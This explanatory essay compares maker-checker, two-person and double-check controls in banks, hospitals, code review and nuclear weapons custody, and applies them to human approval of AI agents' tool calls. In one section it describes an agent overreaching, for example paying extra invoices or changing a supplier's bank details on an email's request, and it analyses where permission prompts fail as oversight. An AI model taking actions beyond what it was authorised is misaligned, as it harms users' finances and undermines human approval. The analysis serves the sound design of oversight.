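# Maker-Checker, Four-Eyes and Two-Person Rules as Precedents for Human Approval of AI Actions

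## What does it mean to separate proposing an action from approving it?

Maker-checker, four-eyes and two-person rules are controls that stop one person from completing a consequential act alone. Banks apply them to payments, armed forces to nuclear weapons, hospitals to medicines, and software teams to code changes. A similar control is now common where companies let AI systems send messages, run commands or pay bills. The system prepares the action, and a person allows or refuses it before it takes effect. Most of these controls have a proposer, the party that prepares an action, and an approver, the party that must consent to it.

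Suppose a company owes a supplier $48,200. A clerk enters the supplier's name, the account number and the amount on the bank's online platform. The platform holds the payment until a colleague with the right to approve it checks the entries and releases or rejects it. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), an article by a Citi fraud-risk manager about a control on the bank's own platforms, calls the clerk the "maker" and the colleague the "checker". If the payment then goes over Fedwire, a US system for large and urgent dollar payments, settlement is immediate, final and irrevocable, according to *Wire Transfers* (FDIC, 2024), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guide for bank examiners. The colleague's review is therefore the company's last sure chance to stop the payment.

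Now suppose an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, does the clerk's part. It has one tool that reads the company's mail and another that submits payments. The agent finds the invoice, picks out the same three entries and produces a request to pay. The software around the model then pauses and shows an employee the supplier, the account number and the amount, with one button to allow the payment and another to refuse it. The bank may see no difference between this payment and the clerk's, but the company now has one person involved instead of two, and the process no longer draws on anything the clerk knew about the supplier that was not in the paperwork.

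### Segregation of duties

The principle behind the checker is segregation of duties, which means dividing a process among people so that no one controls all of it. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), its rulebook for federal managers, lists the responsibilities to keep apart: authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling any assets involved. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of its examination manual, gives the example of a loan officer, who should do no more than one of three tasks: making a loan, paying out the money, or accepting the repayments. An officer who did all three could invent a borrower, keep the money and record repayments that nobody had made.

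Segregation of duties covers more than approval. For example, a bookkeeper who reconciles the accounts at the end of the month has a separate duty, but may discover a false payment weeks after it went out. GAO distinguishes preventive controls, which avoid an unwanted event before it occurs, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards, and tells managers to consider preventive controls first. Requiring approval before an action is a preventive control, and it is most valuable when the action is hard to undo, as with the Fedwire payment.

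Separating duties does not prevent theft when the two employees collude, and GAO concedes that, for this reason, segregation cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls. Separation also fails if one person can fill both roles. FDIC examiners therefore check that nobody with authority to send wires holds more than one set of credentials, since a clerk with two logins could enter a payment under one and approve it under the other. Where an office has too few staff to divide a task, GAO asks managers to design another control.

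### Four ways to involve a second person

In **maker-checker**, also known as the four-eyes principle, one person (the maker) completes an entry before a second person (the checker) sees it, and nothing happens until the checker releases it. In the plain form of the rule, the checker returns a faulty entry instead of repairing it, because someone who corrected an account number and then released the payment would be both maker and checker of the corrected payment. The rule targets both error and fraud. Kayhan lists typing mistakes and breaches of procedure, scams that deceive a single employee, criminals who log in with a stolen password, and theft by the company's own staff. This is a bank's account of what its control should stop, and it doesn't show how often the control succeeds.

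The **two-person rule**, or dual control, requires two authorised people to be present or to act together, with equal roles. One form divides the means of access. In a bank vault under joint custody, two people each hold a key or half of a combination, and the FDIC notes that if both guard their part carefully, only collusion can defeat the control. The other form relies on watching. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *two-person control* as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised individuals, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task, so an attentive guard who does not understand the task would not qualify.

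The two-person rule is mainly meant to stop one person from taking an unauthorised action alone. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, since superseded, also covers error, so that one person alone should be unable to perform either an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. Either person can block the other by withholding a key or stepping in, but neither reviews a finished proposal or approves the other's actions.

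In an **independent double check**, two people do the same work separately and then compare results. Hospitals use this method for medicines. For example, a child who weighs 12 kilograms is prescribed 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, from a syrup that contains 24 milligrams per millilitre. The correct dose is 180 milligrams, or 7.5 millilitres. One nurse calculates the dose without showing the result to a second nurse, who calculates it again from the prescription, the child's weight and the label on the bottle. If the first nurse misplaces the decimal point and writes 75 millilitres, the two results disagree and both nurses recheck the original information.

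*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), a review of research on the practice, defines a check as "independent" when the second person arrives at a calculation without prior knowledge of the earlier one. This matters because people who check a medicine are likely to see what they expect to see, even when there is an error. Some pharmacies separate dispensing and checking in time and space, and staff place items for checking in a different area from the one where they dispensed them.

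In a primed check, unlike an independent one, the second person has already heard or seen the first person's result. If the first nurse says "I make it 75, do you agree?", the second nurse checks with that number in mind. The same two nurses could do either kind of check on the same bottle, and the paperwork may not show which they did.

Independence in this sense applies only to the result. Both nurses read the same prescription, so if a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, both will calculate the same dose of it. The double check guards against slips but offers little protection against fraud higher up the chain. The second nurse can detect an error, but a disagreement shows only that somebody is wrong, not who.

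**Peer review** leaves more room for conversation. In software teams, where it is usually called code review, an author submits a change to a program, colleagues comment on it, the author revises it, and the change enters the shared code once a reviewer consents. Besides refusing a change, the reviewer can suggest a simpler method, point out a case the author forgot, or ask for a test. The main purpose is to catch errors. Where a project requires a reviewer's consent, review also makes it harder for an author to slip in something unauthorised, because the reviewer can veto the change as a checker can. Reviewers normally see the author's finished solution first, which makes this a primed check.

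Organisations use these terms inconsistently. The FDIC uses "dual control" as another name for joint custody, with its two keys. *Maker – Checker*, a page of Oracle's documentation for its banking software, uses the same term for a system in which a second user authorises each operation, which is maker-checker. Citi's "dual approval" is also maker-checker, whereas NIST's *dual authorization* requires the presence and actions of at least two people, each able to detect a wrong procedure. Which arrangement an organisation has therefore depends on when the second person becomes involved and what they have at that point, not on the term it uses.

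Every version depends on the second person examining the proposal. A checker who releases payments unread gives only formal approval, which meets the rule without that examination. Checkers who do examine proposals can still make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that a checker lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that a checker blocks. Approving everything gives a false alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100 per cent, and refusing everything gives the reverse, so judging a checker requires both rates.

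### Initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring

A scheme from economics helps to show where in a decision the second person stands. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain how organisations survive when the people who make the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences, as when managers spend shareholders' money. They divided the decision process into four steps:

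- Initiation is the generation of proposals for using resources and structuring contracts.
- Ratification is the choice of which proposals to carry out.
- Implementation is the execution of the ratified decisions.
- Monitoring is the measurement of how well the decision-makers perform, together with the rewards that follow.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as decision management, since the same people usually do both. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control. They claim that organisations of this type keep management and control apart, which by their definition means that no individual has exclusive rights of both management and control over the same decisions. A person can still manage some decisions and control others, so two clerks who check each other's payments satisfy the definition.

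They also describe a case in which separation is unnecessary. In a small firm where the owner makes the decisions and bears the losses, it is efficient for the owner to handle every step. That argument addresses conflicts of interest but not mistakes. An owner who pays the firm's bills has no reason to steal from the firm, but might still want someone else to check the account number.

Fama and Jensen wrote about companies, partnerships and nonprofits, not vaults or hospital wards, so placing their work in this table is an interpretation.

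| Arrangement | Initiation | Ratification | Implementation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-checker | Maker | Checker | The bank's system, on the checker's release | Other staff, who reconcile the accounts later |
| Two-person rule | Usually someone outside the pair | Usually someone outside the pair | Both people together | Each watches the other during the act |
| Independent double check | Prescriber | Prescriber | First nurse, with the second repeating the calculation | Comparison of the two results before the patient gets the medicine |
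| Peer review | Author, with the reviewer's suggestions | Reviewer | Author or an automated system | Tests and users, after the change is live |

Much of the pattern follows from a distinction in a footnote in Fama and Jensen. Organisations can delegate a decision jointly, as with a board of directors, or divide it into parts for different people, as in a hierarchy. Maker-checker divides the decision, while the two-person rule is joint. The pair mostly share the execution, though, because someone else has normally decided to issue the order that the two officers act on. The second nurse does not ratify in the full sense either, because the prescriber decides whether the child should have the drug at all. The nurse's comparison is closer to monitoring, done early enough to prevent harm.

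### AI agents and permission prompts

A language model by itself produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program that can act, and give the model each available tool's name, purpose and required inputs. The model can then output a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the program carries it out. For the invoice, the call would name the payment tool and supply the beneficiary, the account number and the amount. The program then returns the outcome to the model as text, and the model goes on to the next step. A single task can take many rounds of tool calls.

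The model has no direct access to the bank account. It sends a request to the program, which can hold the request before carrying it out. A permission prompt is a message shown to a person at this point so that they can allow or refuse one action the agent is about to take. Many products also let the person allow all later actions of the same type, which turns a decision about one payment into a standing authorisation. In GAO's terms, the prompt is a partially automated control, because software stops the action and a person decides whether it should proceed.

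In Fama and Jensen's scheme, the agent initiates an action and a person ratifies it. Implementation is also on the agent's side, because the surrounding program runs the call. Fama and Jensen expect this division between management and control wherever the proposer does not bear the loss, and an agent that pays a fraudulent invoice loses nothing.

Approving an agent's action resembles maker-checker because the agent finishes its proposal before the prompt appears, the roles are unequal, and the approver can only veto what is displayed. Like a clerk, an agent can misread a digit or be deceived by a forged invoice. The closest counterpart to an employee's dishonesty or overstepping is overreach, an action by an agent that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. An agent told to pay one invoice might pay three that are overdue, or replace the supplier's stored bank details because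 of a request in an email.

Having a person approve an agent's actions has little in common with the two-person rule. The person and the agent do not perform the act together, and the agent is not there to stop the person, who could make the payment alone on the bank's website. In NIST's definition, two people both watch continuously, whereas someone answering permission prompts sees the work only when the program stops, and may be doing something else in between.

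The prompt is also a primed check rather than an independent one, because by design it shows the approver the agent's result before the approver has formed a view. An employee can make the check independent by noting the account number and amount from the invoice before reading the prompt, but the software does not require this.

The match with maker-checker is also incomplete because one person often fills several of the human roles. FDIC examiners check whether different people set access rights, originate payments and approve payments. Someone who runs an agent at their own desk often chooses its permissions, gives it the task and answers its approval prompts, and the agent may be working under that person's login.

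## How does maker-checker work in banks, and why do wrong payments still get approved?

In 1997 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, listed the four-eyes principle among the things a supervisor should look for before licensing a bank. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) quotes the Committee's wording, which covers "segregation of various functions, crosschecking, dual control of assets, double signatures, etc." The Committee's current principles date from its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). Under Principle 9, a sound control programme requires "appropriate segregation of duties", according to the Bank for International Settlements' executive summary, *Principles for Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*. The Committee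 also warns that staff who hold conflicting duties without dual controls may be able to conceal losses and errors. It does not say how a payment screen should work, so banks and their software suppliers decide.

### From entry to release

Before the clerk can enter the $48,200 payment, an administrator has to create the user accounts and set which bank accounts each person can see, whether they can enter or approve payments, and up to what amount. An administrator who could do this alone could invent a checker and log in as that person. Many systems therefore apply maker-checker here too, requiring a second administrator to confirm each new user and their rights.

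The clerk then logs in and enters the payment, and the software runs the checks that need no judgement. It confirms that the payer has enough money, looks for a recent identical payment, and tests whether the account number is well formed. An international account number, for example, contains two check digits computed from the rest, so a single mistyped digit makes the number invalid, but a valid number that belongs to the wrong company still passes. The software then stores the entry as awaiting approval.

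The entry now appears in a queue that approvers can open. When someone presses the approve button, the software compares that person's user ID with the ID stored on the entry and blocks the approval if they match. A clerk with two user IDs can still get past this check.

The checker's next step varies most between banks and is the one software controls least. The checker sees only the maker's version of the payment on the screen. To test it, the checker needs something the maker did not type, such as the invoice, the purchase order, or bank details that the company confirmed with the supplier earlier. Some systems force part of this comparison through re-keying, in which the checker types the amount or account number again and the software releases the payment only if the two entries match. Oracle's manuals for Flexcube, its banking software, describe a variant in which the approver must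 enter chosen fields before the system displays the rest of the transaction.

Re-keying is an independent check if the checker works from the invoice, but if the checker works from a slip the clerk filled in, it tests only whether the checker copied the slip correctly. Either way, it protects only the fields the checker types, and a forged invoice will mislead both the clerk and the checker.

If the checker returns the entry, the maker's corrected version needs a new approval. If the checker approves the entry, the software sends the payment to a network such as Fedwire. An audit log records who entered, changed and approved the payment, and when. The log can't stop a payment, but an auditor can use it to find a checker who approved forty payments in two minutes, or two employees who approve only each other's work.

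Maker-checker only works if the checker approves a transaction before the bank releases the money. The FDIC describes an embezzlement at a US institution with less than $500 million in assets, where a domineering senior officer ran more than half of the loan portfolio. The board had given him a very high lending limit and usually reviewed and approved his loans only after he had made them, when even a careful review was too late to stop the bank from lending the money.

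### Amount thresholds

Few organisations can afford several careful reviewers for every payment, so they require more approval as the amount rises. A company might choose a schedule like this one:

| Amount of the payment | Approval needed after the clerk's entry |
|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | One colleague |
| Over $10,000, up to $250,000 | One manager |
| Over $250,000 | One manager and the finance director |

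Under these rules, the $48,200 payment needs a manager's approval. The software checks the amount, sends the entry to the right queue and holds it until everyone on the list has approved it.

Makers can also avoid a threshold by splitting a payment. A clerk who wants to keep the finance director out of a $300,000 payment can enter two payments of $150,000. Banks counter this with daily limits on the total that one user can send or one beneficiary can receive. A threshold based only on the amount also doesn't account for other signs of risk, such as a recent change to the supplier's bank details.

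In lending, the need for a second person's approval may depend on who is making the decision as well as the amount. At the six Swiss banks that Brown and colleagues studied, a loan officer's rank and the amount the bank stood to lose if the client failed determined whether the officer could settle the client's credit rating alone. Officers knew these internal rules, so they could predict before starting a rating whether a colleague would review it.

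### Four failures

Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, in August 2020. According to Judge Jesse Furman's opinion for the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), Citibank handled payments on a large Revlon loan and had instructions to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Law, explains that the only way to do this in Flexcube as part of the wider restructuring was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and to route the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank.

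Citibank required "six-eye" approval for the transaction. An employee of Wipro, an outsourcing company, entered it as maker, a second Wipro employee checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, but he filled in only one. The checker and the manager also believed that one was enough, and the manager wrote that the principal was going to the wash account. So Flexcube sent the lenders nearly $900 million of Citibank's own money.

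Citibank had written instructions that named all three fields, and the court found no sign that anyone meant to do harm. The approvers correctly confirmed that the entry matched the maker's intention. But nobody tested their shared belief about what the software would do with it, for example by reading the instructions or a list of the outgoing wires. More approvers with the same belief would probably have approved it too. The maker noticed the error himself the next morning during a routine review.

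Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's running page on the litigation, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

Citigroup, Citibank's parent, made a far larger but less costly mistake in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), citing the Financial Times, a payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day. The Financial Times traced the figure to a rarely used back-up screen whose amount field was pre-filled with zeros that the employee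 had to delete.

A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after Citigroup posted the payment, when they detected a problem with the bank's account balances (Fortune, 2025). The sum may have looked like an ordinary entry on the payment screen, but it could not be reconciled with any bank's balance. Citigroup reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The published accounts do not say what the official who approved the transaction looked at. Anyone who had compared the amount with the original instruction would have seen the difference, so the official most likely did not make that comparison. The entry screen also apparently had no limit that would reject an impossible sum. *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, published by Entrepreneur, reports that Citigroup called the episode an inputting error and said the transaction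 was too large to have gone through anyway. The public cannot inspect the controls behind that claim. *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) reports that the bank had ten "near misses" of at least $1 billion in the previous year. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of large errors that checkers stopped.

Probably no authorised person at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, looked at the fraudulent payment orders sent in its name in February 2016. Intruders used the bank's connection to Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, to order 35 transfers totalling about $951 million from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million, of which $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

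That year, Swift warned its members that attackers in such cases had obtained valid credentials of operators authorised to create, approve and submit messages. The software cannot distinguish a thief using stolen maker and checker logins from two employees doing their jobs. Researchers at BAE Systems, a defence and security company, analysed malware that they believed the attackers had used. It altered Swift's software on the bank's computers, deleted records of the transfers and tampered with the printed confirmations that staff would otherwise have read. The control lacked a link between each login and a living person, such as a physical device that a thief would have had to steal separately for each role. Swift later made separating operators' duties one of the security controls it requires of its members.

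In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, an Indian state-owned lender, disclosed about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions at a single Mumbai branch. According to the bank and India's Central Bureau of Investigation, a deputy manager and a junior colleague had sent Swift messages guaranteeing overseas loans to the jeweller Nirav Modi's companies without the required collateral or credit approval. Indian newspapers, quoting investigators, also reported that the deputy manager had shared his Swift password with Modi's staff. Either arrangement would defeat the maker-checker rule, because the maker and checker would be colluding or would be the same person.

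The two officials could keep the scheme going for years because the bank's Swift terminal was not connected to its main ledger. They sent the guarantees without entering them in the books, so colleagues who reviewed the branch's accounts had no entries to compare. The scheme came to light in January 2018, after the deputy manager had retired, when the companies asked for new guarantees and his successor asked for cash as security. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, blamed delinquent employees and failed internal controls, and said it had warned banks about misuse of Swift since 2016. The controls lacked an approver with no part in the scheme and an automatic record that people outside the branch could reconcile.

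### Does review change the proposal?

In the bank cases, the bad entries all reached an approver or an approver's login. A second person can also affect a decision earlier, because someone who expects a review may prepare a different proposal. Brown and colleagues tested this with 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers gave 3,661 small businesses between 2006 and 2013.

The six banks used the same rating model. It turned a firm's accounts, age and repayment history into a quantitative score. The loan officer then answered seven questions on topics such as the quality of management and the outlook for the industry, marking each as below average, average or above average. The model combined both parts into a rating from 1 (highest risk of default) to 8 (lowest). The officer could override that rating after writing a report explaining why. For 8,188 ratings, a credit officer then reviewed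 the file and accepted or corrected the proposed rating, and for the rest the loan officer's proposal was final.

The banks linked loan officers' pay or prospects to the amount they lent, so these officers had a reason to want good ratings for their clients. Credit officers had no stake in the amount lent but some stake in the quality of the loans.

Brown and colleagues compared each proposal with the rating the same client would have received if the loan officer had answered "average" to every question and made no override. Officers who faced a review raised ratings by an average of 0.28 steps, compared with 0.06 for officers who had the last word. After adjusting for the client's score, size and industry and for the officer's experience and gender, the difference was about 0.2 steps. That is equivalent to roughly one client in five getting a rating one step better than it would have without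 the four-eyes rule. The officers facing review did not appear to put in less effort, since they answered "average" and left the model's rating alone about as often as the others.

Credit officers expected some of this and lowered proposals by 0.12 steps on average. Subtracting that from 0.28 leaves 0.16, so in the raw averages clients received slightly better ratings with review than without it. Credit officers mostly corrected overrides, which stood out in the file because they required a written reason. They reversed about one override in six but left inflated answers to the seven questions almost untouched. Loan officers with more experience of the system used the questions to raise ratings, while newer ones relied on overrides.

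The loan officers' judgement still had some value. At two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could match 3,889 ratings to later repayment outcomes, which included 161 defaults. Clients whom loan officers had upgraded defaulted less often than their scores predicted, whether or not the rating had needed approval. The credit officers' corrections had no detectable relationship with default, so their review made the process look stricter without measurably improving the ratings' accuracy.

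The evidence that review caused the inflation is weaker than the sample size suggests. Three banks sent more than 90 per cent of their ratings for review and two sent almost none, so the comparison is largely between banks, which may differ in other ways. At the only bank with many reviewed and many unreviewed ratings, the estimated effect fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although it rose to 0.16 when the researchers stopped adjusting for the loan officers' characteristics. They attribute the drop to the close link at that bank between an officer's experience and the need for approval, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

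Brown and colleagues also cite a contrary finding from Tobias Berg's 2014 study of mortgage lending, in which internal risk management did reduce credit risk. They suggest that the results differ because a mortgage decision rests mostly on figures that a reviewer can check, whereas a loan officer learns about a small firm's prospects by dealing with its owner. If they are right, a checker adds most when the evidence for a proposal is in the file.

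### Do two people take fewer bribes than one?

Credit officers and loan officers had different interests. Bribery experiments test what happens when both people can profit from the same wrong decision. Requiring two people to agree should make bribery harder, because the briber has to win over both.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the four-eyes principle with 192 participants at the University of Munich, using a game with real money and neutral language. A "briber" with 12 units could offer any part of them to an "official", and the experimenter tripled whatever the briber sent. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and took 24 from the "public". The public was either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The official could also keep the bribe and do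 nothing, which cost the public only 4. The same people played together for ten rounds.

In two versions of the game, a pair of officials decided jointly. Each chose privately, and if they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they had one minute to exchange anonymous messages. If they disagreed even after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official had a veto. Schikora counted a deal as successful only if the officials accepted the money and delivered the favour.

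| Who decided | What each official received | Average bribe offered | Successful corrupt deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | The full tripled bribe | 3.18 units | 25% |
| One official, with two bribers and two officials in the group | The full tripled bribe | 3.16 units | 25% |
| Two officials jointly | The full tripled bribe each | 3.58 units | 47% |
| Two officials jointly | Half the tripled bribe each | 4.15 units | 42% |

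Pairs of officials completed nearly twice as many deals as lone officials. If the two had decided independently, each with a 25 per cent chance of going along, they would have agreed on about 6 per cent of deals. The increase held when each member of the pair received a full bribe, so it does not depend on dividing the money. Splitting the bribe lowered the success rate only slightly, while bribers offered more, apparently to make up for the split.

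Schikora's explanation is that corrupt deals depend on trust, because no court will enforce them. The briber pays first and must hope that the official delivers. A lone official is tempted to keep the money and do nothing, but the briber then stops being generous in later rounds. Two officials who discuss the problem are better at seeing that delivering the favour earns more over ten rounds. The lone officials' lower rate therefore reflects some broken promises as well as some honesty, and the veto does nothing if neither official wants to use it.

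Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree on a bribe before paying it. Companies also use the rule this way. Siemens, for example, stressed the four-eyes principle in its internal guidelines after a scandal over bribes to win contracts. In the experiment, requiring two bribers made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The game included a 0.3 per cent chance of detection, with exclusion from the experiment as the penalty.

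The two experiments conflict on whether a second person reduces corruption, but they changed different people's decisions, so both could be right. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, a student paper by Horten at the University of Passau, reports that the rule increased corruption in Schikora's experiment and in one by Frank and colleagues, but reduced it in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. Horten points out that the pair could communicate in both experiments that found an increase. That fits Schikora's account of how groups reason, but the three games were designed differently, so comparing them can't isolate communication as the cause.

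Angelovski, Marazzi and Szekely open a 2024 study of joint cheating with a bank cashier who must find a willing colleague because of the four-eyes rule. The cashier takes a risk by asking, since the colleague could report the request. Schikora's participants did not face this risk, because each pair received the bribe together and knew that they had. The game also had no penalty beyond the official's fixed cost of 4 units. For both reasons, it probably overstates how easily two bank employees would collude. It is closer to a case like Punjab National Bank, where the accomplices had worked together for years. Banks try to prevent such partnerships by moving staff between posts. In a 2004 experiment, Klaus Abbink found that rotating the officials reduced bribery, because a briber who met a new official each round could not build up the trust that the deal required.

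## What does the two-person rule for nuclear weapons guarantee?

A bank can sometimes recover a wrong payment, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile, so the US armed forces require the second person to be present during the work. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, or with certain components that each service designates. As in NIST's definition, each person must be able to detect a wrong procedure. Each must also understand the safety and security requirements that apply to the task.

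The U.S. Air Force (2020) calls its version the two-person concept. It establishes no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person touched nothing. If three people are working there, one may use a lavatory inside the zone, provided that it gives no access to the weapon and the other two know where their colleague is. The person controlling entry can't count as the second person for someone inside, presumably because the work is hard to watch from the door.

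Team members must also take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong act. They must maintain the two-person rule until authorised colleagues relieve them or they have secured the weapon.

### Who can be one of the two

Anyone with physical access to a nuclear weapon needs certification under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program. The U.S. Air Force doctrine publication *Nuclear Surety* (2020) says this process continues throughout a person's assignment. Commanders look for behaviour that shows integrity, reliability and loyalty to the United States. Two people who hold only interim certification can't form a team.

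The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from teams that may have access to a weapon. This information concerns how someone might deliberately cause an unauthorised nuclear detonation, so the rule keeps the knowledge needed to defeat the safeguards away from the people who handle the weapons.

The safety rules for a particular weapon can make an exception to the two-person rule and authorise one person to act alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) gave "alert fly" as an example, apparently meaning flights by aircraft on alert. The Air Force still forbids a pilot with interim certification to fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot may do so.

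People may also deviate from the two-person concept in an emergency that immediately threatens someone's safety or the security of a weapon. War plan exercises do not count as emergencies. Even in an emergency, nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

### Inside a Minuteman launch centre

Crews in underground launch control centres remotely monitor and command Minuteman III, the US land-based intercontinental missile, which is kept in unstaffed silos. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires two certified officers on duty in each centre, one of them the crew commander.

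One officer at a time may sleep. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act if the blast door is unsecured, if the seals on certain launch equipment are in doubt, or if someone has unlocked the container of authenticators, the materials used to test whether an order is genuine. Both must also stay awake for most visitors. At other times, locks and seals partly replace the second officer's observation.

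A launch order reaches the crew as a coded message. Both officers must authenticate it, confirming that it comes from the authorised source, before they send any command to enable or launch missiles. Until then the enable and launch switches stay in their normal position. The missiles also need specific coded inputs before launch, and the Air Force does not let any individual or courier team hold a combination of codes that would reveal the information needed.

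The officers then have to act together. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. Its source for this concerns Titan II, a missile the Air Force retired in the 1980s. Minuteman also requires both officers to act together, although the Air Force has changed the controls over the decades.

A crew's launch command counts as one vote, and a launch normally needs a second vote from another crew in the squadron. If only one crew votes, a timer delays the launch for at least 30 minutes so that the other crews can cancel it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start cancelling it immediately. If no one cancels it before the timer runs out, the single vote takes effect. The single-vote option is probably meant to let a crew carry out a genuine order after an attack has destroyed the other launch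 centres.

This arrangement depends on at least two centres being able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one centre can do so, the Air Force normally removes its launch codes but leaves the code for blocking a launch, so its crew can stop a launch but not start one. At higher states of readiness, a lone centre can regain the ability to launch, but only with two full crews on duty, both of which must authenticate the order.

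The two officers carry out a decision that someone else has made. They check where the order came from, so a reckless order from the authorised source would pass.

### The President's decision

Only the President can authorise a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. The President identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes that he reportedly carries on a card. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman would join a conference to authenticate the order and ensure that the President was fully informed, but was not in the chain of command for a launch.

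The two-person rule governs custody of nuclear weapons and execution of the President's order to use them. It should stop a technician or launch officer from acting alone, but it does not require a second person to agree with the President. Military personnel must follow legal orders. An officer could in theory refuse an illegal one, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order.

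The main argument for this arrangement is speed. A missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a nearby submarine in perhaps half that time. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles arrived.

That argument is weaker when the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first, since the President might have time to consult. Several bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would restrict first use or declare a policy against it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that some experts go further and see a risk of miscalculation when a single decision-maker can launch on warning. Defenders of the current system reply that the President can always wait, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

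The source of the President's power partly determines whether Congress could require a second person's consent. The Congressional Research Service calls that power inherent in the constitutional role of commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* attributes it largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first put in writing in 1948. If the power rests mainly on tradition, a later government could change it more easily.

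According to *Nuclear command and control*, an online encyclopedia article, the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 provides that work on AI must not undermine the principle that carrying out a presidential nuclear decision requires "positive human action". This keeps a human role in carrying out the decision, but one person still makes it.

### How much the Air Force promises

The U.S. Air Force has softened its description of what the two-person concept achieves. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. The 2020 instruction aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is closer to the Department of Defense's definition of "prevent", which means making an unwanted event less likely without absolute assurance that it will not happen.

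The Department makes the same qualification about its safeguards as a whole, describing them as layers that reduce the potential for single points of failure and give "acceptable assurance" of safe operation. The two-person rule is one of those layers, along with screening, codes, locks and guards. Its effect is hard to separate from theirs, so the absence of any known unauthorised launch does not show how much the rule contributed.

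### From Minot to Barksdale

An incident in 2007 tested the custody side of the system. On 29 August, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared twelve cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, as part of a programme to retire them. The missiles were mounted on two pylons, racks that fit under a bomber's wing and held six missiles each. All twelve should have had dummy warheads, but the six on one pylon still had nuclear ones.

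The Air Force's investigation, which reported in October 2007, found a series of skipped checks. Crews were using an informal schedule that did not reflect a change in which missiles were due to go. The airmen in the storage bunker did not properly inspect the pylon with the nuclear warheads, and the crew that collected it did not catch the mistake. Staff in the munitions control centre did not check a database that would have shown the pylon was not ready.

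The loaded bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. The next morning, an officer from the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to have dummy warheads, and signed for a cargo of twelve unarmed missiles. After the flight, the bomber stood at Barksdale for about nine hours before a ground crew noticed the nuclear warheads, about 36 hours after the missiles had left the bunker.

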